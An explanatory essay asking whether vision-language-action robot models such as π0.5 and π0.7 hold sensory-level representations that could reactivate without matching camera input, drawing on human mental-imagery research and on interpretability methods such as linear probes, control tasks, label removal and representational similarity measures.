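# Whether Vision-Language-Action Robots Have Sensory Representations That Could Be Tested for Perception-Like Activity

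## The question and the parts of a vision-language-action robot

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. Engineers usually build one from a vision-language model, a network that answers written questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. In people, remembering or imagining an object can reactivate parts of the visual system used in seeing it. A VLA also processes images, so one can ask whether it has internal states at a comparable level, and whether anything other than a camera image can produce them.

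A robot arm stands at a table while a camera records a red block in front of it. Someone lowers an opaque cup over the block and asks the robot what colour the block was. The robot answers "red". The network may have kept the word "red" from a moment ago, or it may still have the earlier picture among its inputs. It may have guessed, because most blocks in its training data were red. Or the numbers in the part of the network that processes images may have returned to roughly the pattern they had while the block was in view, including the details of its position, tilt and shade. Only this last possibility resembles seeing the block again, but the spoken answer is the same in every case. The question concerns activity that a researcher could measure, and answering it would leave open whether the robot experiences anything.

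### Layers, activations, tokens and attention

A neural network does arithmetic in stages called layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers (vectors), combines them with weights fixed during training, and outputs new vectors. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. Activations change with every image while the weights stay the same, so anything in a network that resembles seeing a block again must show up in the activations.

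Most VLAs are transformers, networks that work on a sequence of positions. A token is one of those positions together with the vector in it. Writers on language models mostly mean a piece of a word by it, but Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, use the term for any slot in the sequence, whether the slot holds text, a patch of an image or a robot action. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, write the work of one layer as

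z(i+1) = z(i) + f(z(i)),

where z(i) is the activation at layer i and f(z(i)) is the change that the layer computes. Because a layer adds to what is already there, visual detail from an early layer can survive into a late one, though nothing guarantees that it will.

Part of the change comes from attention, the operation that lets tokens exchange information. For each token, the layer computes how much weight to give every other token and mixes in their contents in proportion to those weights. An attention mask determines which tokens can draw on which others. The mask matters for the covered block because a word can change the vector at an image position only if the mask lets information pass from the word to that position.

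### One control step

A useful example is π0.5 ("pi oh five"), which the robotics company Physical Intelligence published in April 2025. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) links to public code for π0 and π0.5 and offers the company's newer models through a hosted service. Testing for perception-like activity requires a network whose activations outsiders can record, and several research groups have already recorded those of π0.5.

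The step begins with camera images. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot with a forward camera, a backward camera and one on each wrist. The model computes movements from the forward and wrist camera images.

The visual encoder turns each image into a grid of vectors before the model processes any language, including the instruction. π0.5 inherits its encoder from PaliGemma, an open vision-language model. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *PaliGemma*, used an encoder called SigLIP, which has about 400 million parameters (trained weights) and was first trained to match images with text. The encoder divides an image into small squares and assigns each one a vector, called a patch feature. *PaliGemma 2* (2024) gives the size of each square as 14 by 14 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 squares.

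A single linear layer then projects each patch feature to the language model's width, which is 2,048 numbers in π0.5. The layer processes each patch separately, so it can rescale or discard parts of a patch feature but cannot mix patches. Each projected feature fills one position, called an image token, in the input of the backbone, the language-model part of the VLA. In π0.5, the backbone has 18 layers and about 2 billion parameters. Three cameras at 224 pixels would give it 768 image tokens. It also receives tokens for the instruction and for the robot's joint positions, which π0.5 writes out as text.

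Inside the backbone, image tokens and instruction tokens can attend to each other. Beyer and colleagues chose this arrangement for PaliGemma so that the task could influence how the model processes image tokens, and π0.5 keeps it. From the first backbone layer onwards, the vector at an image position can therefore contain information from the instruction as well as the image.

The model next produces two outputs in order. It first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then computes movements to carry it out. Black and colleagues express this as a product of two probabilities:

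π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, ℓ).

Here o stands for the current images and joint positions, ℓ for the overall instruction, s for the subtask and a for the movements. (The paper's symbol for the subtask is ℓ with a hat.) The movements depend on the overall instruction only through the subtask text.

The action layers come last and produce the robot's movements. In π0.5 they form a smaller transformer of about 300 million parameters, called the action expert. It starts from random noise in 50 slots, one for each of the next 50 actions, and turns the noise into a usable movement in ten rounds. In each round the expert computes a correction, and the model applies a tenth of it. The action tokens can attend to the image and instruction tokens, but no backbone token attends to the action expert, so a movement plan that forms in the expert cannot alter the image tokens during the same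 step. The result is a chunk of 50 target positions, which is about a second of movement at 50 positions per second. Simple motor controllers follow these targets, and the cycle starts again with new images.

Designs differ most at this final stage. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added one extra token to each of a range of vision-language models and trained a small network to turn that token's final vector into actions. Everything the motors receive must therefore pass through one vector, whereas the expert in π0.5 can attend to individual image tokens. Zhang and colleagues also found that the visual part of the model limited control performance more than the language part did. This makes the encoder a sensible place to look for sensory representations, although it does not show what form they take.

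The newest model in Physical Intelligence's list of releases is π0.7, from April 2026. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a larger network with the same basic design. It also receives earlier frames as well as the current one, which is directly relevant to the covered block.

| | π0.5 | π0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual encoder | about 400 million parameters | about 400 million parameters |
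| Backbone | about 2 billion | about 4 billion, encoder included |
| Action expert | about 300 million | about 860 million |
| Camera input for movement | current frames from three cameras | up to four cameras, with up to six history frames each |
| Other pictures | none | up to three generated images of the near future |
| Actions per chunk | 50 | 50 |
| Rounds from noise to movement | 10 | 5 |

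### The covered block in these terms

The two models differ once the cup covers the block. The only images in π0.5's formula are the current ones, so the next control step uses pictures of the cup and no earlier pictures. However, text about the block might remain. π0.5 chooses subtasks less often than it computes movements, so if it wrote "pick up the red block" just before the cup came down, that text can keep steering the action expert for a while afterwards.

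Such a text is a label-level representation, an internal state that carries only a category or description, as a classifier's output does. A sensory-level representation keeps where things are and how they look, including their orientation and shade. For example, the block might be scarlet and sit square to the table's left edge in one trial, and be brick red, near the middle and turned by 30 degrees in another. A label-level state is the same in both trials ("red block"), while a sensory-level state differs. A state's position in the network does not determine its level, because a patch feature might carry little beyond a category and a late backbone layer might still carry the block's tilt.

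A non-perceptual task is one whose relevant content is not in the current image. Two examples are asking the robot for the colour of the hidden block and asking it to imagine a red block on an empty table.

Reactivation is the return of a content-specific, sensory-level state when the matching input is absent. For the covered block, the patch features or image tokens would have to partly reproduce the pattern that this block produced when it was visible, including its tilt and shade, while the cameras show only the cup. A general rise in activity would not count, nor would a pattern that a blue block under the cup would produce equally well.

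Persistence is easier to get. It means that a state the network computed earlier from a real image stays available without being generated again. This happens within every control step of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, because the model computes its intermediate results for the images and instruction once and reuses them through all ten rounds of the action expert. If the cup falls during those rounds, the expert keeps using the results computed when the block was uncovered. The arm can also keep executing movements that the model computed before the cup fell. π0.7 executes 15 or 25 actions from a chunk before switching to a new one, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds at 50 actions per second.

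The history frames of π0.7 extend this to seconds. The model samples them one second apart and compresses them into as many tokens as a single frame would take. A picture of the uncovered block can therefore remain in the input for some time after the cup comes down, and that picture alone could explain a state specific to the red block. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 performs as well as or better than specially tuned models on tasks that require memory. This is good evidence that the frames help, but the model could perform these tasks without reactivating a sensory representation.

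The remaining term, modulation, is a change that language or a goal makes to the processing of an image that is present. For example, "pick up the red block" and "push the cup aside" might produce different vectors at the block's image tokens although the pixels are identical. The attention mask of π0.5 permits this in the backbone. A researcher who found it would learn something about how words affect visual states while the block is in view.

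The generated images in π0.7 do not fit neatly under any of these headings. A separate model generates an image of what the scene should look like a few seconds ahead, and π0.7 passes it through the same encoder as the camera images. If the generated image shows a red block with the cup removed, the encoder receives red pixels that did not come from a camera. The encoder is still responding to a picture, and the interesting step, producing an image of the block from words and a view of the cup, happens in the other network.

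### Dividing the question

The covered block raises three questions, and answering yes to one does not answer the next. The first is whether the VLA has a sensory-level state at all. The second is whether that state can carry specific content without matching input. The third is whether a measurement could distinguish such a state from a label.

If these robots have no sensory representations, the inquiry ends, because a network that immediately reduced every picture to names would have nothing to reactivate. A robot's success at grasping a block doesn't prove that it represents the block's position and orientation, since it may have learned where blocks usually stand. There is also some reason to doubt that the encoder captures this information. Beyer and colleagues remark that encoders trained like SigLIP typically lack spatial and relational understanding, which was part of their reason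 for training the encoder further along with the language model.

Even if a VLA has a detailed internal record of position and shade, a digital camera has one too, and it records nothing of the scene with its lens cap on. Whether a VLA can represent a scene without a matching image is a separate question, and evidence that internal states can override the current image does not settle it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded activations from π0.5 during one task and copied them into its action expert while the robot faced a different scene. The robot followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. A specific internal state therefore drove behaviour without a matching image, but it seems to have encoded a path through fixed points in the workspace. When the researchers ran a similar test on a physical arm and moved the object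 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still acted at the recorded position in all 50 runs, closing on the wrong block if one was there and on air if none was. The researchers also inserted the state themselves, so the experiment does not show whether the network could produce one unaided.

Even if a state does appear on its own, a researcher could misidentify it. Suppose the researcher lowers the cup, trains a small model to read colours from the image tokens, and gets "red". Attention may simply have carried the word from the instruction to the image tokens, in which case the researcher has found a label in a visual part of the network. The method of reading can also hide the difference between a label and a sensory-level state. Bhardwaj and colleagues averaged the activations of π0.5 over all tokens and could then read how far a task had progressed, well enough to help flag failing runs. Averaging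 suits a single quantity such as progress, but for the covered block it would blur the patch-by-patch layout that shows the difference. A better target is something that no word in the trial supplies, such as the block's angle when the cup came down.

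## What the human visual system does when nothing is seen

Neuroscientists have run a version of the covered-block experiment on people, with striped discs in place of blocks. A participant looks at a disc whose stripes lean at some angle, the disc disappears, and ten seconds later the participant has to reproduce the angle. Most people do this well, but as with the robot's answer "red", success does not show whether they kept an image of the stripes or only remembered that they pointed to two o'clock. So researchers measure activity in the visual cortex during the ten seconds.

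### Early and higher visual areas

Signals from the eyes reach the early visual cortex (V1, V2 and V3), at the back of the head. These areas form a map in which neighbouring points in the scene affect neighbouring neurons, and each neuron responds only to a small part of the view. Dijkstra (2024) explains in *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery* that any change in the position or tilt of an edge therefore changes the pattern of activity. When a person looks at a tree in the wind, the pattern differs from moment to moment, and very few neurons would stay active throughout.

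The higher ventral areas lie along the underside of the brain and include a long ridge called the fusiform gyrus. Their neurons respond to much larger parts of the view, and the same ones may fire for a chair whichever way it faces. The areas differ in degree, since scene type also affects early visual cortex and an object's location also affects the higher areas. Still, early visual cortex is the natural place to look for a sensory-level representation in a person, because a pattern in a higher area might represent little more than a category.

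Connections between these areas run both ways. Signals travel from early to higher areas during seeing, and most researchers assume that they travel back during imagining. Such feedback rarely makes a neuron fire by itself and mostly increases or decreases existing activity. Dijkstra describes a proposal in which feedback during imagining suppresses background activity that does not fit the imagined object, and the remaining activity forms the pattern. Total activity could then stay flat or even fall while the pattern becomes more specific, and researchers would miss this if they checked scans only for increases or decreases in activity.

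### The imagery debate

The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn argued that mental images are depictive, meaning that they lay out the parts of an object in space as a picture does. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that they are symbolic, closer to a description of the object. In Kosslyn's experiments, people took longer to move their attention between two places on an imagined map when the places were further apart. Behaviour alone could not settle the disagreement because, as Pylyshyn replied, people know that longer distances take longer to cross and may simply act on that knowledge.

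Brain imaging seemed able to settle the debate because early visual cortex is laid out like a map. Dijkstra describes a 2004 experiment in which Klein and colleagues asked people to imagine a bow-tie shape lying flat or standing upright. The flat shape produced activity along the horizontal line of the map and the upright shape along the vertical line, as the depictive view predicts. Other studies found no reliable activity there, and researchers still disagree after more than three decades of scanning. Dijkstra attributes much of the disagreement to method. If participants may imagine a tree of any size in any place, each trial produces a different pattern in early visual cortex, and averaging the trials erases the patterns.

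### From seen to imagined

A stricter test, called cross-decoding, uses a decoder, a statistical model that learns to identify a stimulus from brain activity. Researchers train the decoder on activity recorded while people look at stimuli, then apply it unchanged to activity recorded while the same people imagine them. If it identifies the imagined stimulus more often than chance, the two kinds of activity share a pattern. Dijkstra lists successes in early visual cortex for striped patterns, letters, objects and shapes. In a related study, researchers described artworks as combinations of small striped patches and measured how early visual cortex responds to such patches. They could then predict which artwork a person was imagining. The prediction rested on simple visual features such as edges, so a name or a category would not easily explain the result.

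In many of these experiments, participants had seen the stimulus shortly before imagining it, so a trace of the real image might have remained. Stecher and Kaiser (2024), in *Representations of imaginary scenes and their properties in cortical alpha activity*, reversed the order. Their participants read three-sentence descriptions of 16 natural scenes and imagined each one for four seconds while scalp electrodes recorded brain rhythms. They looked at matching photographs only afterwards. Decoders trained on one task and tested on the other could tell open scenes from closed ones and cluttered scenes from tidy ones, using activity from about 750 milliseconds or more after a photograph appeared. They could not tell natural scenes from man-made ones, and the result for individual scenes fell just short of significance (p = 0.068). Words alone can therefore produce brain activity that partly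 resembles seeing, but in this experiment the activity resembled a late stage of seeing and reflected the general character of a scene.

It is harder to say how much of the shared pattern is visual. In *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They showed six people more than 8,000 photographs and captions each, and also had them imagine scenes from captions they had memorised. Decoders trained on responses to both photographs and captions identified the imagined scenes better than decoders trained on responses to either alone. The combined decoders had more training data, which may account for some of the gain. But the result also fits the researchers' expectation that imagery is at least as conceptual as sensory.

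Tian, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating internal representations underlying knowing and experiencing*, found evidence for this inside the visual system. Participants saw two pictures, received a number indicating which one to visualise, and then judged whether a test picture was exactly the same. In the higher ventral areas, decoders trained on brain activity from seeing the pictures could tell imagined animals from imagined large objects. They also measured how similar each region's activity was for different objects and compared these similarities with those in CLIP, a network trained, like π0.5's encoder, to match images with captions. CLIP has one half for images and another for text. The pattern of similarities in the left lateral occipitotemporal cortex resembled that in the image half, while the pattern in the fusiform gyrus resembled that in the text half, even though the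 fusiform gyrus is part of the visual system.

A decoder trained on a visual area's responses to seen objects can identify imagined ones and still be relying on information organised like language. With meaningless shapes, which have no names, decoding from seen to imagined worked only in one region of the parietal lobe, towards the top of the brain, and only under a lenient statistical threshold.

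Striped patterns avoid the problem of names, but their orientation can be decoded for misleading reasons. *Visual working memories are abstractions of percepts* points out that orientation decoders rely partly on how the stripes meet the edge of the disc, so a decoder can succeed without reading the neurons tuned to that orientation. Eye movements could also affect decoding, because a participant's gaze may drift along the remembered stripes. In *Eye Movement-Related Confounds in Neural Decoding of Visual Working Memory Representations*, researchers addressed this by training their decoder on stripes that participants had only viewed, after checking that gaze position during viewing did not reveal the angle.

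### When early visual cortex takes part

Dijkstra proposes that early visual cortex takes part in imagery when the person imagines fine detail, and may not otherwise. People often leave detail out. In one study she cites, most participants who imagined someone walking into a room and knocking a ball off a table had not imagined basic features such as the ball's colour. Studies of visual memory also fit the proposal. A table in *Multi-Voxel Decoding and the Topography of Maintained Information During Visual Working Memory* lists several experiments in which people remembered an exact orientation and researchers could read it from V1. When people remembered faces or scenes, researchers could read the category from higher areas that specialise in them.

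The main evidence that mental imagery does not require early visual cortex comes from patients with brain damage. Some patients who became blind after a stroke in the back of the brain still report vivid mental images. Other patients with damage to the temporal lobes lose much of their imagery but see almost normally. Julian Kutsche, Isaiah Kletenik and colleagues found that brain injuries that caused a loss of imagery were all connected to one region of the fusiform gyrus, according to a summary in Mass General Brigham's *Research Spotlight*. Meta-analyses that pool many brain-scanning studies also tend to find consistent activity during imagery in higher visual areas but not in early ones.

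Dijkstra's reply to the meta-analyses is persuasive, since pooling studies with different stimuli would blur activity in early visual cortex even more than averaging trials does. Her reply to the patient studies is weaker. She suggests that the patients' images may lack fine detail, but says that nobody has yet tested this with controlled tasks. The proposal also needs a measure of detail that does not come from the brain scan. Otherwise, a researcher could explain any failure to find activity by saying that the participant had imagined too little detail.

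### Visual content without experienced imagery

Some people cannot form mental images at will, a condition called aphantasia. Researchers usually identify it with a 16-item questionnaire, scored from 16 (no imagery) to 80 (as vivid as seeing). *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (Jin, Hsu and Li, 2024) cites one study that found a prevalence of 3.9% when it counted everyone who scored 32 or less, and 0.8% when it counted only those who scored 16.

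If remembering an image means picturing it, people with weak imagery should have less visual information in early visual cortex while they remember. Weber, Christophel and colleagues (2024), in *Working memory signals in early visual cortex are present in weak and strong imagers*, tested this with 20 people who scored in the top quarter on the imagery questionnaire and 20 who scored in the bottom quarter. In each trial, participants saw two striped discs for 0.4 seconds each, with a burst of visual noise after each disc to prevent afterimages. The digit 1 or 2 then showed them which disc to remember. For the next ten seconds the screen showed only a small dot, and then participants turned a new disc to the remembered angle. The discs had 40 possible angles, 4.5 degrees apart, and each participant completed 320 trials.

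A decoder reconstructed the remembered angle from V1 to V3 throughout the delay, with accuracy 12% above chance. If that means percentage points on the study's scale, the decoder missed by about 34 degrees on average, compared with 45 for guessing. The signal was weak but reliable, and about as strong in weak imagers as in strong ones. Weber and colleagues calculated that their data were about five times more likely if the groups did not differ than if strong imagers had more information about the angle. The decoder also performed above chance for the five participants who scored in the aphantasia range. In both groups, participants whose angles were easier to decode also reproduced them more precisely (r = 0.73).

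The angle of the disc that participants could forget was readable early in the trial and then dropped to chance, so a passive after-effect of seeing does not explain why the other angle remained readable. The brain was actively maintaining that angle, though the experiment does not show whether it held one continuous state or kept rebuilding the angle from information held elsewhere. Weber and colleagues trained their decoder on the memory task itself, so their result shows that early visual cortex contained the angle, but not that it did so in the form used for seeing. On this point, *A gradual transition toward categorical representations along the visual hierarchy during working memory, but not perception* mentions an earlier finding that a decoder trained on stripes people saw while attending to something else also worked while they remembered stripes. Some participants may instead have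 kept their attention on the places where the stripes had pointed, and attention to a place leaves a readable trace in early visual cortex without any image of stripes.

The finding about aphantasia is based on more than five people. Tian and colleagues compared people with and without imagery and found no difference in how well their decoders generalized from seen to imagined objects in the higher ventral areas. Because the questionnaire depends on self-report, people with aphantasia could have images and merely describe them differently. Jin and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they also describe tests that do not depend on self-report. In one, each eye is shown a different image, and perception switches between the two. Imagining one of the images beforehand makes most people more likely to see it first, but this effect is very small in people with aphantasia.

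Liu (2026), in *A Neural Model of Conscious Mental Imagery and Aphantasia*, concludes that reactivating visual cortex is not enough to produce experienced imagery. In Liu's model, generation produces the first sensory reactivation, integration binds the features into an object or scene, and amplification strengthens the result until it becomes conscious. If the model is right, people with aphantasia have normal generation but impaired integration and amplification. The theory still needs direct tests, but Dijkstra cites a study that fits it, in which the visual areas of people with aphantasia looked normal but had lost their functional connection to frontal and parietal areas.

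### Telling imagined from real

A brain that uses the same areas for seeing and imagining could mistake one for the other. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) treats this as a drawback of being able to imagine. These mistakes are useful to researchers because they show that an imagined stimulus has entered the same process as a seen one.

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, compared three explanations of how people keep the two apart. The brain might process them separately, so that they never mix. It might discount whatever the person intended to imagine, in which case a real stimulus that matched the imagined one would often go unnoticed. Or it might add the two signals together and judge the sum, so that a stimulus seems real when

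p + i > c,

where p is the strength of the signal from the eyes, i the strength of the imagined signal, and c a threshold.

About 270 people, taking part online, imagined stripes leaning in a given direction while watching visual noise. On the last trial, real but very faint stripes appeared in the noise without warning. Each person had only one such trial, because anyone who knew that real stripes might appear would start looking for them. When the real stripes matched the imagined ones, 41% of participants judged that they had seen something real, compared with 25% when the real stripes were perpendicular. Among participants shown matching stripes, those who judged them real rated their imagery as more vivid on average than those who did not (3.1 against 2.2). A second experiment with 339 people showed no stripes, and those who wrongly thought they had seen some again reported more vivid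 imagery. Both results fit the sum explanation and contradict the other two.

Nadine Dijkstra then led a brain-scanning study, published in *Neuron* in 2025, to find where in the brain the sum arises. According to Madhyamam's *How the brain tells imagination from reality*, 26 people took part. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* says that participants imagined stripes leaning left or right while looking at a noisy screen, then said whether a real pattern had been there, which was true half the time. The real pattern leaned either the same way as the imagined one or the opposite way. The strength of activity in the fusiform gyrus on both sides of the brain predicted whether people judged a pattern to be real, whether that activity came from seeing or imagining. *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* reports that trial-to-trial fluctuations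 in this activity predicted mistakes. The anterior insula, a region deeper in the brain, seems to turn the signal into a yes-or-no judgment.

Signal strength cannot be the only cue that something is real, since people can vividly imagine a pink elephant without taking it for real. No one has shown that the fusiform signal causes the judgement, either. Dijkstra told Scientific American that showing this would require stimulating the region, which is technically very difficult.

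### Four criteria for reactivation

These experiments suggest four criteria that a test on a machine can borrow, none of which depends on neurons or on reports of experience.

**Content specificity** requires the state to carry a detail that the cue does not supply. Weber's participants saw only a 1 or a 2, and nobody could work out an angle from either number.

**Transfer from seen to unseen.** A decoder trained only on visible stimuli should still identify the content when the stimulus is absent. This criterion depends on the previous one. Dijkstra and Fleming trained decoders to tell clear from unclear seeing, and these could also tell vivid from faint imagining with 52 to 53% accuracy, where chance was 50%. The signal that transferred reflected the strength of the experience rather than its content.

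During imagery, the content should return at the sensory level, in a form comparable to the one it has during seeing. The language-like activity in the fusiform gyrus shows that a region's location in the visual system does not guarantee this. Researchers therefore have to establish what a region represents during seeing before they interpret its activity during imagery.

**An effect on later perception or judgement.** If the system uses the returned state as it uses one produced by seeing, that state should change how the system handles the next stimulus. *Mistaking imagination for reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues, 2021) found in three experiments that people who imagined a striped pattern were more likely to report seeing that pattern, and that expectation did not explain the effect. A remembered word can also bias a judgement, so in the covered-block case, the hidden block's tilt,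 not only its colour, would have to affect how the network processes a faint block that appears afterwards.

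## What probes, similarity measures and interventions can show

A probe is similar to a brain decoder. It is a small model trained to predict a property, such as a block's colour, from a neural network's activations, while the network itself stays unchanged. Networks are much easier to study than brains because researchers can record every activation exactly, repeat a trial at will and edit a state to see what happens. But a successful probe is as ambiguous as a successful decoder, because it doesn't show whether the network represents the covered block's colour as a label or in a sensory-level state.

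### A probe for red and blue

The simplest probe is linear. Bhardwaj and colleagues write the one they trained on π0.5 as

φ(z) = w · z + b,

where z is an activation vector, w a list of weights of the same length and b a constant. To tell red from blue, the probe outputs "red" if the result is above zero and "blue" otherwise.

Suppose a network's state consists of two numbers, one for the block's colour, from strong red (positive) to strong blue (negative), and one for its tilt in tens of degrees. The table compares this detailed network with two poorer ones. The label-only network stores only the colour name, as 1 or −1. The position-only network stores only how far the block stands to the left of the tabletop's centre.

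| Block in the image | Detailed | Label-only | Position-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet, turned 10° | (0.9, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| brick red, turned 40° | (0.6, 4) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| sky blue, turned 10° | (−0.5, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| navy, turned 40° | (−0.8, 4) | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) |

Training on the detailed network can start from w = (0, 0) and b = 0. Whenever the probe misclassifies a red block, the training rule adds the block's state to w and 1 to b, and for a misclassified blue block it subtracts them. The scarlet block scores 0, which counts as "blue", so w becomes (0.9, 1) and b becomes 1. The brick-red block then scores 5.54, which is correct. The sky-blue block scores 1.55, which is wrong, so the subtraction gives w = (1.4, 0) and b = 0. With these weights the four blocks score 1.26, 0.84, −0.7 and −1.12, all correct, and tilt no longer affects the score because its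 weight is 0.

The same weights also classify all four blocks correctly in the label-only network. They do so in the position-only network too, although it has no information about colour, because the red blocks happened to be on the left. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a network has a detailed visual state, a stored word, or only a position that happened to match the colour.

In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained probes on vision-language models processing diagrams of lettered shapes joined by lines and arrows. In pilot runs, a probe for the colour of shape A reached 100% accuracy on some patches by giving the colour of whatever shape was there, without identifying it as A. They fixed this by adding diagrams without an A, for which the correct output was "not present".

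The progress probe on π0.5 has a similar weakness. It was trained to predict the share of time remaining in a successful run, so anything that changes steadily during a run, such as the arm's distance from its goal, could help it do so. The probe explained 83% of the variation in that share, but a probe on PaliGemma, which has had no training on robot actions, explained 69%.

A failed probe is also hard to interpret. As *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, failure shows only that a linear probe could not decode the property at the location tested.

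### Controls for the probe and the data

A flexible probe can reach high accuracy by memorising which example goes with which answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They were training probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. They then defined

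selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one's higher control-task score showed that it could memorise more.

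High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but it isn't evidence of sensory detail and can even be evidence against it, because a network with less detail can score higher. Suppose the random tags are "A" for the scarlet and sky-blue blocks and "B" for the other two. In the detailed network, a linear probe can learn these tags perfectly from the tilt, so selectivity is 100 − 100 = 0. In the label-only network, the two red blocks have identical states, as do the two blue ones, so a probe gets at most half the tags right and selectivity is at least 50.

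Similarly, in Hewitt and Liang's results, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that the first layer may make a word's identity easier to read. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also found that control accuracy is substantially lower when the network has random weights, so it depends on the representation as well as the probe. Selectivity is therefore better suited to choosing a probe than to ranking representations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That is reasonable, but a stored label "red" also encodes colour, so high selectivity does not show that a representation is perception-like.

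An untrained network provides a different baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions. This happened because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, the paper reports that a probe could partly tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT, a language model, after researchers had replaced all its weights with random ones.

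The same is likely with images. An encoder with random weights scrambles the pixels, but red pixels usually still produce different numbers from blue ones. If a probe does no better on the trained encoder than on a random copy, training has not made the colour easier to read. This baseline is also useful once the cup is down. A probe should then find no information about the block in a random network, so if it succeeds, the images or the wording must contain a clue to the answer. The baseline can't rule out that a probe on the trained network is reading a label learned in training.

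Matched pairs control for accidental correlations, such as one between a block's colour and its position. The researcher makes two images that differ only in the block's colour, so that every position occurs once with red and once with blue, and the position-only network drops to chance. Pairs can still differ in unintended ways. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compared clean and corrupted versions of the same problem, and reports that cues such as digits or length still differed within a pair. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that probes on matched texts succeeded trivially because of such surface markers. Researchers can guard against this by requiring the probe to beat a classifier that uses only surface features. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires a margin of 10 percentage points over a classifier that uses only word content.

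For the covered block, the most useful pairs share a label. If two scarlet blocks stand in the same place, one turned by 10 degrees and the other by 40, the label-only network produces the same state for both, so no probe can separate them. However, a network could still pass this test if its state for the second block contained only a more detailed label, such as the words "strongly tilted".

### Transfer and label removal

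Cross-decoding in brain studies involves training a decoder on seen stimuli and testing it on imagined ones. The same method works for networks, using a probe trained on trials where a block is visible and tested on trials where it is hidden. If the probe succeeds, it cannot be relying on a code that exists only in the hidden trials, as a probe trained on those trials might.

The probe can fail just because the states have shifted. Suppose that lowering the cup subtracts 1 from the first number of every state in the detailed network. The red blocks now have −0.1 and −0.4, the blue ones have −1.5 and −1.8, and the probe outputs "blue" for all four. The red blocks still score higher than the blue ones, so the states still distinguish the colours and only the threshold is wrong. Subtracting the average of the hidden trials from each state before applying the probe fixes this.

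A network that stores only a label can pass a cross-decoding test. If it represents a visible red block as (1, 0) and keeps that state when the cup covers the block, a probe trained on the visible block will work perfectly on the hidden one. For the same reason, when decoders trained on objects people saw also worked on objects they imagined, this left open whether the shared information was visual or closer to language. A state left over from the real image also passes, since it is already in the format the probe was trained on.

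To exclude the label, the researcher can remove everything that it predicts and try to decode what is left. In the simplest version, the remainder is

r = z − m(label),

where m(label) is the average state over all trials with that label. In the detailed network, the red blocks average (0.75, 2.5), which leaves (0.15, −1.5) for scarlet and (−0.15, 1.5) for brick red. The blue blocks average (−0.65, 2.5) and leave the same two remainders. Colour is gone, but the second number still separates a tilt of 10 degrees from one of 40. The label-only network leaves (0, 0) for every block, so there is nothing to decode.

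The position-only network still passes this test because position is correlated with tilt in these four trials. Its remainders are 0.5 for the two blocks turned by 10 degrees and −0.5 for the two turned by 40. The researcher therefore has to vary tilt, shade and position independently, as well as remove the label.

It is also easy to remove too little of the verbal information. If the network has produced the description "brick-red block, turned to the right", subtracting an average for "red" leaves most of that description in the state. The removal should cover everything about the state that could be predicted from the words in a trial, including any the model wrote. Testing a property that varies continuously, such as rotation, helps because few descriptions distinguish 31 degrees from 34.

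### Comparing whole sets of states

Probes test for one property at a time. Similarity measures compare how two networks arrange a whole set of items, which makes them useful when the networks' vectors differ in length.

Representational similarity analysis measures how far apart each network's states are for every pair of items, puts these distances in one table per network, and correlates the two tables. The comparison of brain regions with the two halves of CLIP used this method. Centred kernel alignment uses tables of similarities instead. It centres each table so that every row and column averages zero, multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the tables' norms. The result is 1 when the centred tables are proportional.

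Mutual nearest neighbours is easier to work out by hand. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, define it as

alignment = (1/n) × Σ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k.

Here n is the number of items, N(i) is the set of the k items closest to item i in one network, and N′(i) is the same set in the other. The measure is the average share of neighbours the two networks have in common. Wang and colleagues judge closeness by the angle between vectors, but straight-line distance keeps the arithmetic simple.

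With the four blocks and k = 1, scarlet and brick red are each other's nearest neighbours in the label-only network, and so are sky blue and navy. The position-only network gives the same pairs because the red blocks stand close together and so do the blue ones. Each block has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the alignment is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1, although one network represents colour and the other position.

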